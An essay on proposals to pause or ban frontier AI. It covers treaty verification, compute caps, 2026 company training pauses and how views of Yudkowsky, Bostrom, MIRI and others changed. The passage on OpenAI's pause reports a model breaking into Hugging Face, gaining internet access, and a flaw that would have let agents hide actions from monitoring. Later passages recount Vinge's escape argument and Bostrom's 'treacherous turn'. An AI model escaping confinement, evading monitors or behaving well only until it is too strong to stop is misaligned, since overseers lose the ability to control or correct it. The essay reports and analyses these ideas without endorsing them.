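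Companies have already bought millions of chips, so governments would also have to find those. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, large data centres should be straightforward to find because intelligence agencies probably know where they are, but small ones are harder. Each country would collect its own chips while international inspectors watched, mainly to reassure other countries. A country that hid 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days at full speed. It would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, so a few hidden chips would matter much less if dangerous systems took that much computation.

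Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets countries check on one another with satellites, thermal imaging and other remote sensing, and with methods for finding out what particular chips are running. Inspectors would first have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an existing one. Training usually requires chips to exchange data constantly, so fast connections between them are a useful sign of it. The sign is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it would for customers.

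### Why nuclear inspection is easier

Sandberg defended treaties in January. Stellar Moments reports that he thought even dull documents nobody wants to read have an enormous influence on behaviour. But he also pointed out that nuclear weapons require large enrichment plants, while AI is harder to monitor because it is becoming more efficient and needs less equipment.

A better training method can produce the same AI with less computation, so *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides for its limits to fall over time. Nuclear inspectors can keep looking for the same quantity of enriched uranium, because the amount needed for a simple bomb doesn't shrink every year.

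Nobody knows how much computation the smallest dangerous training run would take. If it now takes 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's cap, and algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, a dangerous run would fit under the cap in two years. At a threefold improvement a year, that would take about four years, and if the ban slowed improvement to 20% a year, about 25.

A treaty that controlled only chips might therefore fail soon, which is why MIRI would also restrict research into algorithms. Its ban on large training runs would help too, because researchers couldn't test new methods at that scale. But researchers can test many ideas on small computers, and inspectors can't detect that work by satellite. A stolen AI model is also easier to spread than a stolen bomb, since anyone who has the file can copy it.

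In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares verification to the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia could each check that the other was getting rid of nuclear weapons. He also cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He presents these as partial precedents and doesn't claim that the proposal is normal. The ban on biological weapons is also a warning, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

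### The objection from authoritarianism

More argued in January that only a global authoritarian regime could stop people from developing AI, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, raised a similar objection at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit on 18 November.

Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wanted to stop the biggest training runs indefinitely. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, make them more secure, and train narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hendrycks said he had once favoured narrower rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Hodak replied that enforcement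 would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The objection is stronger if the ban has to last. At first, inspectors would need to watch only large data centres, but as training became more efficient they would have to watch smaller ones, and eventually perhaps ordinary offices and homes. They would also have to stop people from doing or sharing certain kinds of research. The ban would have to cover every country, because one would be enough to build a superintelligence, so nobody could escape the rules by moving abroad. Officials could justify almost any search by citing the danger of extinction, and a government that wanted to stay in power forever could use the same surveillance and censorship to do so.

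But this describes the early years of Hendrycks's pause poorly. A few companies run the biggest training runs, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Watching them would be more like inspecting nuclear power stations than spying on the public. Even MIRI's much stricter limits would leave most people alone, because 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars when new.

More's objection applies better to the controls on research. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would put auditors inside selected organisations, including some that used to do AI research. Its notes also suggest that countries might explore expanding the legal concept of crimes against humanity. The United States has kept nuclear weapon designs secret by law since 1946 without becoming a tyranny. But far more people can do AI research than can build a bomb, and many of them need only a computer.

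So More is probably wrong that every ban requires authoritarian rule, but he could be right about a permanent ban. If Yampolskiy is correct that nobody can ever make superintelligence safe enough, the controls would have to tighten for as long as the technology kept improving. A temporary ban like Yudkowsky's could avoid the strictest controls if somebody solved alignment within a few decades. Yudkowsky would accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent what he considers near-certain death, but someone who puts the risk at 2.6% has much less reason to accept it.

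Stopping development could do other harm besides restricting freedom. Collier says that more mainstream AI safety organisations think the book's chip limits would be impossible to implement, and would wreck the world economy if they could be. The damage would depend on the details of the restrictions. People could keep using existing models under MIRI's agreement or Hendrycks's pause, so they wouldn't lose what AI already does for them. But investors have spent enormous sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and many would lose their money. Delaying AGI would also, in More's view, lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

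### Company pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both showed in 2026 that a leading company can stop some of its training. According to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had stopped training the model responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. In September the company paused training of all its most capable models because one had gained limited access to the internet.

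The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut it off from the internet, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research later reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

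Anthropic's pause was still in force in early December. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security.

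Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. In October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus. The blogger believes the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but doubts it cost the company much. Its products still came out, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. An index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove investors welcomed the delay.

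Amodei called a six-week pause very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as adding that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors. A company that stopped for two years would therefore lose its lead, and AI would go on improving elsewhere. These pauses are good evidence that companies can tolerate stopping for a few weeks, but they provide very little evidence about a ban.

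### Slowing down together

In July, 1,224 people who worked at AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* quotes its call for "technical and governance tools" that would "buy time to address emerging risks". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed and wrote that superintelligence shouldn't belong to only a few institutions.

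In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's improvement be slowed but not halted. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. But he argued that another year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed.

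Companies can't easily carry out the plan alone. Competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. Karpf (2026) also questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of a man whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Outside evaluators might answer part of this concern, but Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised.

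The companies also have no agreed way to measure their pace. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed in November that companies use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This would make it possible to compare companies' base models, but it could miss a model that became more dangerous through later training.

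Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit training, so it doesn't slow development, but it might help a later agreement by getting companies used to inspection.

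By November Amodei wanted laws that included speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still opposed stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The point about authoritarian states is an argument against stopping unilaterally. It doesn't apply to a treaty that China also obeys, and Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support one.

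China's cooperation would be hard to get. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of the country, and Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. At a discussion reported in Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), three Stanford academics agreed that neither companies nor governments could really slow AI development at the time.

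The two governments agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said his government would propose a system for warning each other of AI incidents. As of early December, the two governments do not appear to have agreed to limit training. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to let inspectors visit each other's missile sites until 1987.

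## How the positions have changed since the 1990s

Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but in 1996 he wanted people to build it as fast as possible. He took the idea of superintelligence from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist who thought no government could prevent it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

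Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it merely lets someone else get it first. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For every day the captors spent thinking, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. Strict rules in the machine's programming might make it safe, but he thought they would also make it less capable, so competitors would build machines without such rules.

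More still shares Vinge's doubts about laws, and Yudkowsky shares his doubts about confinement. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results and thought there might be worse ones, but he expected the Singularity to come anyway and hoped people could influence how it began. He thought connecting people more closely to computers would probably be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch.

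### The Extropians' answer

In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea of the singularity critically. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians' mailing list in September.

The commentators argued mostly about how sudden and unpredictable the change would be. More was sure human-level AI would come, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Hanson thought people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and computers had helped engineers design chips without making chips improve any faster. Sandberg worried that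 if new technology grew faster than it spread, one small group might end up dominating everyone else.

Vinge wasn't persuaded, and in the posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) he rated a very sudden takeoff, spread across many small networked devices, as the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because software would become too complex for people to manage. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that superhuman intelligence would bring big changes. In the same discussion, Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's view that AI would advance through "a few big wins", expecting it to need many small insights instead. The two were still arguing about this in 2008.

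### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky had found Vinge's idea in a library copy of Vinge's book *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he recalled reading a single sentence about it and thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading that sentence, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced that the essay included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

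He had a moral argument for haste. If some things really are right and others wrong, he thought, a superintelligence would probably discover which and act accordingly. If nothing is right or wrong, a world in which AI had killed everyone would be no worse than the present one. He concluded that he should go ahead in either case. He also feared that weapons based on nanotechnology would destroy humanity if superintelligence didn't arrive first. More now argues similarly that delay is dangerous because something else may kill people in the meantime.

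In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. He founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with donations from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development.

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to be good automatically. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the goals and internal design that an AI would need in order to be benevolent, and how its psychology was likely to differ from a human's. He had realized that a machine could know what was right without caring about it, which was the flaw in his moral argument. A small change to the goals of a superintelligence that always did the right thing could produce one that was just as clever but did something terrible. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Goertzel still calls dishonest.

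But he still expected to build the machine himself, and changed his mind later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he realised he had to stop and admit that he didn't yet know how to do it. He dates this to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would actually have done. Yudkowsky and Ruby's summary in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the last step in 2003.

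He partly blames his upbringing for the delay. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a century earlier, governments would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that defended technology against people who predicted famine and wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. He grew up seeing people who warned about technology as the bad guys. According to *Rationality Reading Group*, people had also rewarded him for believing that intelligence mattered more than experience or wisdom, which made it easy to assume that a very intelligent machine would turn out well.

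The old posts show that he was in a hurry in the 1990s, but the account of his motives depends on his memory. He changed his mind after finding a mistake in his reasoning, and then a larger one in his plans. Experiments didn't prompt the change, because nobody had an AI remotely like the ones he was describing.

This history is partly to Yudkowsky's credit, because it shows that he can give up a belief on which he has built his career. But *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* finds that "some dramatic and confident belief" has guided each stage of his work, and that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong. That is a good reason to discount his certainty, but a much weaker reason to return to his earlier view, since the flaw he found in it is real.

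Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 account thought he had become too cautious. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building a powerful one. He therefore thought that a group that insisted on solving friendliness beforehand was unlikely to build powerful AI first, and that its work would then probably not affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness wasn't a separate part that someone could add, and that AI researchers who warned about rivals building powerful AI first were ignoring problems that looked fatal to him. Legg was right about the race, and DeepMind became one of the leaders, but that didn't solve the problems Yudkowsky was worried about.

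### Joy and Kurzweil

In April 2000, three months before Yudkowsky founded his institute to speed up AI, Bill Joy called for people to give up such technologies altogether. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case in a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Joy had assumed chips would stop improving at their usual rate by about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics then convinced him that this rate could continue until 2030, giving people computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000.

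Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might be able to copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but a small group might use these three technologies with little more than knowledge. He proposed "relinquishment", under which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and seeking certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check compliance, and scientists would take an oath like a doctor's to do no harm.

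Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but thought broad relinquishment would fail. The research that could produce an engineered plague could also cure diseases, so a government would have to forbid nearly all of it. He argued that only a totalitarian state could do that, and that the work would continue underground in the hands of the least responsible people. This fits his general view of technology in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which finds exponential growth in fields from electronics to biology, so a ban would have to hold back many of them at once.

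Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, with narrow rules such as a ban on nanotechnology that can reproduce in the natural environment. He also wanted people to develop defences, and pointed to the success of antivirus software. Max More also replied to Joy, in an essay called "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". Yudkowsky, who wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible when Joy wrote, is now much closer to Joy's position than to Kurzweil's or More's.

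But Joy's proposal was broader than Yudkowsky's, because he wanted to restrict several technologies and gave no obvious point at which work on them could resume. Yudkowsky wants to ban one kind of machine until somebody knows how to make it safe, and he still looks forward to most of the other things the Extropians hoped for. Kurzweil's point about cures is weaker against Yudkowsky, because biologists could keep looking for treatments during the ban, though without the superintelligence that More thinks they may need.

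### Bostrom's route to *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom was also central to the early movement. In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+, the host of the January 2026 discussion. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom said a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning all matter in the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one like that. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

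Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such a mistake is very easy to make. If programmers told a machine to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If they tested its behaviour first, it might behave well until it was too strong to stop, a possibility he called the "treacherous turn". In 1998 he had been confident that the creators' wishes would mostly determine the future, but by 2014 he thought the main problem was getting those wishes into the machine.

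Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom came to this view by reasoning. The book appeared two years after neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images, but its argument doesn't depend on them. That made it useful whatever kind of AI people built, but it also meant Bostrom had little to say about how training on human writing might affect a machine's goals. Critics such as Collier still fault Yudkowsky for saying too little about this.

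Bostrom never wanted humanity to go without superintelligence forever. In a 2023 interview with the magazine *UnHerd*, he worried that fear of AI might grow so strong that nobody would ever build superintelligence, which he thought would be tragic. In his 2026 paper on timing, he considers when people should launch it and how long they should wait. His emphasis has changed partly because hardly anyone with power was worried about AI in 2014, while many were by 2023. Someone whose opinion stayed the same throughout could reasonably have warned of too little fear at first and too much later.

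### Why MIRI stopped trying to solve the problem itself

After Yudkowsky's change of mind, his institute turned from speeding up AI to making it safe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky dropped the word "Singularity", which he said had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and explained that his work had little to do with the steady improvement of computer chips. The institute sold its old name in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

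The Singularity Institute had critics among people who took the danger from AGI seriously. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critical review of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The review quotes the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, as generally agreeing that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute hadn't answered clearly in writing.

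In a 2013 conversation, transcribed in MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained MIRI's strategy to Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (a computer science graduate student) and Dario Amodei (then a biophysicist). Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He planned to recruit people who could do the necessary mathematics and to raise the money to pay them. He said that friendly AI didn't have to be built in MIRI's basement, but that the project that built it would need to be far more concerned with safety than any existing project was.

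He saw little point in offering safety research to an ordinary AI company thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, because he thought it would probably be too late to make its system safe. If engineers started with a safe overall design, they could use many kinds of components in it, including some that learned from data. But he knew of no way to make a powerful system friendly if it was built from arbitrary parts.

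Steinhardt disagreed. He thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could apply it. Amodei doubted that a vision system would make an AI dangerous just because nobody understood exactly how it worked. They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky said that if you draw 1,000 balls from a well-mixed barrel, you learn a lot about the next ball from it. But he thought becoming superintelligent would change an AI's circumstances so much that earlier tests would be like draws from a different barrel. He also thought that each time an AI rewrote its own code, it could make a permanent mistake about its goals.

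Muehlhauser said the easiest way to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI", which was very different from what someone thinking about safety from the start would design. AI companies built something close to this kluge and trained their systems to behave well only afterwards. By Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2013, that was the wrong order. The success of the new methods therefore made him more pessimistic, even though the resulting systems were often helpful and polite.

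MIRI was also disappointed with its own research, and said in December 2020 that the main line of work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that people stop hoping to save humanity and instead try to help it "die with slightly more dignity". As an example, he said that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, had made it more likely that somebody would try to read a dangerous system's intentions before the end, even if the attempt failed.

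In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and had noticed that the public and politicians were more willing to listen after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

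Yudkowsky set up his research programme because he didn't trust civilisation to deal with the problem. He turned to governments after losing hope in that research, not out of any new faith in them, so he can campaign for a treaty and still expect disaster.

The sceptics in the 2013 conversation also changed their positions. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and now wants companies to slow down, and Karnofsky later joined the company. They still differ from Yudkowsky on the point Steinhardt raised, because Anthropic's approach depends on making systems safe after they have been trained.

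### Christiano's warning in 2026

In the same transcript, Muehlhauser briefly mentions that Paul Christiano is developing mathematics from a MIRI workshop. Christiano then took a different approach from MIRI's and worked on the safety of systems that learn from data. In 2016 he and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on practical safety problems, and he later helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings. He was one of the best-known people to take the danger seriously while rejecting Yudkowsky's near-certainty and his picture of a sudden takeoff.

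On 10 September 2026 Semafor reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was supporting a warning from an Anthropic researcher that AI might cause human extinction.

His statement differs from his earlier views mainly in timing. In 2023 he had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. "Meaningful" could describe a lower figure than either of these. But someone who gives 22% over an unspecified period can still think there is time to prepare, which is much harder to believe if the danger is in the very near term. Faster progress in AI could by itself explain the change, even if he still thought alignment was about as hard as before.

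A gradual takeoff was supposed to give people years to learn from weaker systems. If those years have mostly passed, Christiano can be right that progress is gradual and still share much of Yudkowsky's alarm without adopting the rest of his theory.

### Those who hardly moved

Several people who were already arguing in the 1990s or 2000s hold much the same views today.

| Person | Earlier view | Recent view |
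|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 1998: later improvements are harder, so AI won't suddenly explode in power | 2023: many AIs will compete under the law |
| Max More | 1998: superintelligence will speed change up without overturning everything | 2025–2026: change will still be gradual, and going without AGI is a grave risk |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2000: a broad ban would require dictatorship and drive research underground | 2023: anyone who agrees to a pause may fall behind those who don't |
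| Anders Sandberg | 1998: one group could use fast progress to dominate the rest | 2026: many imperfect safeguards may be enough |
| Ben Goertzel | 2010: study early AGIs, then decide together whether to pause | 2025: halting development is next to impossible |

Kurzweil has been the most consistent. In 2023 he declined to support the call for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, partly because he found that limit too vague. He also repeated much the same argument he had made to Joy, that people who obeyed would lose out to those who didn't. More's expectations about the speed of progress have also hardly changed since 1998, when he joked about taking "smart drugs" and treating computers with respect in case he was wrong. His argument about ageing, however, has become more urgent.

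Sandberg has developed his views more than he has reversed them. In 1998 he worried about who would control a powerful technology, while much of his later work is about how humanity could survive if somebody misused it or lost control of it. Goertzel is the only person in the table who has clearly abandoned a policy, though his opinion of AGI itself is as favourable as ever.

People who lost faith in existing institutions have moved in opposite directions, some trying to work around the institutions and others demanding more from them. Goertzel concluded that nobody could stop AGI, so he wants to build a good one quickly. Hendrycks lost patience with the companies and now asks for a halt to their largest training runs. MIRI gave up on researchers finding a solution in time and asks for even stricter measures.

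New evidence and methods have mostly changed people's views about how much time is left. Joy concluded from better chips that the danger was decades away, not centuries, and MIRI concluded from language models that it wouldn't finish its research in time. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had decided that superintelligence was dangerous long before there were any systems to experiment on. Dalrymple has become more optimistic, at least partly because he came to accept moral realism.

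## What the debates have done to public and political talk about AI risk

For most of the time since the 1990s, few people outside a small circle followed these arguments. Some of those who did went on to found AI companies, so the warnings may have helped create the danger they described. Wider attention came mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the debates from people's reactions to the technology.

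### How warnings helped to found AI companies

Shane Legg worked for Ben Goertzel's company before writing a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They had no product in mind, and a prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks.

Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised with money from the investor Peter Thiel. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis walking nervously on stage in San Francisco that August. According to *Book Review*, a newsletter's account of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. In December Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind.

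Accounts differ on where Hassabis met Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, they met at the conference. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that they met at a party at Thiel's home, where Hassabis talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess and got a proper meeting the next day. Both could be true if the party was part of the same trip. Hassabis also said he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so he must already have had Thiel in mind. The evidence that Yudkowsky helped is good, but it doesn't show that DeepMind would have gone unfunded without him.

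Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took up the cause of AI safety after reading Yudkowsky, invested in DeepMind. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrects the claim that he invested from the start. His fund joined in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The main evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the founding of OpenAI is a Twitter post by Sam Altman from 3 February 2023. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and was "critical in the decision to start openai" (quoted in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his testimony counts for a lot. But Yudkowsky had been accusing people like Altman of endangering everyone, and Altman may have overstated Yudkowsky's role to counter that criticism.

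Older evidence supports a milder version of this claim. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", so a small group of enthusiasts could easily have had influence. In early 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, for reading a draft of the post. Elon Musk had recommended the same book in 2014, and the two men helped to found OpenAI in December 2015.

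Distrust between founders then led to more AI companies. According to Infobae, Nate Soares told a podcast in September 2026 that Musk went into AI because he didn't trust Google, and that Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In Soares's telling, almost every leading company exists because its chief executive didn't think anyone else should be in charge. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography suggests that Musk himself prompted Google to buy DeepMind by bragging to Google co-founder Larry Page about his own stake in DeepMind. The founders meant each new company to be a safer competitor, but each one also gave the others a reason to hurry.

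The warnings clearly influenced who founded the leading companies, but it is much less clear that they made AI arrive sooner. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Arguments about superintelligence had no obvious role in either advance. Large technology companies would probably have built language models eventually without the warnings, perhaps under managers who had never heard of alignment.

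### The words and the public statements

The debate's effect on vocabulary is easier to trace than its wider influence. Yudkowsky's early term was "Friendly AI". By 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell was speaking of "value alignment", and that year MIRI published a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The big AI companies now have staff with "alignment" in their job titles. But the word's meaning changed as it spread. When a company says a model is well aligned, it often means that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, which MIRI would not count as solving the problem it works on.

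"P(doom)" began as something of a joke among readers of LessWrong. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) explain it in a leading scientific journal, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, as the current name for an estimate from a survey of researchers. The term is convenient for broadcasters because it turns a complicated opinion into a number, but it also encourages people to compare numbers that refer to different events.

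The public statements came from organisations close to the debate. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement of May 2023.

| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign? |
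|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | No |

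The three company heads signed the only statement that didn't ask their companies to stop anything. The 2025 demand was much closer to Yudkowsky's than the 2023 one was, and it came a month after he and Soares published their book. But it drew support from people who had probably never read him, from Prince Harry to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, so the book doesn't fully explain that support. In 2026, staff at AI companies organised their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

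The release of new models largely determined when people spoke up. The pause letter appeared about two weeks after GPT-4. According to Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), more than 1,000 scientists signed it in a campaign led by Musk and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

Yoshua Bengio's case helps to separate the influence of the arguments from that of the models. He had read a few papers on AI safety over about ten years but hadn't written on the subject, because he thought superhuman AI was a long way off. Seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind about the timing. The arguments alone hadn't been enough to make him speak publicly, but he could draw on them when he did.

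### Two debates in front of an audience

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell in Toronto, arguing for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

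The result means very little. Von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Nobody knows how many people replied. The organisers first gave the result as 61% to 39% and corrected it later. Even a random sample of 500 audience members would have had a margin of error of about four points.

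Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes don't show this, because people can switch in both directions. A side that starts with more supporters also has more to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched, the motion would have lost 6.7% of the audience and gained 3.3%. Support would have fallen from 67% to about 64%, as reported, even though both sides had been equally persuasive.

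The audience also didn't hear two clear positions, because LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side for different reasons. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it wasn't coming in the foreseeable future. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected this difference had helped LeCun and Mitchell, because it made LeCun look moderate. LeCun also compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million and the AI risk above 10%, which is more than ten million times as high.

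A much larger audience watched the next debate. On 17 September 2026, the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett hosted four guests on his podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*, to discuss whether AI could make humanity extinct. According to Infobae, the episode had more than 1.6 million views on YouTube in less than a day. Bartlett had each guest put an estimate of the chance of extinction in an envelope.

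| Guest | Estimate in the envelope | By the end |
|---|---|---|
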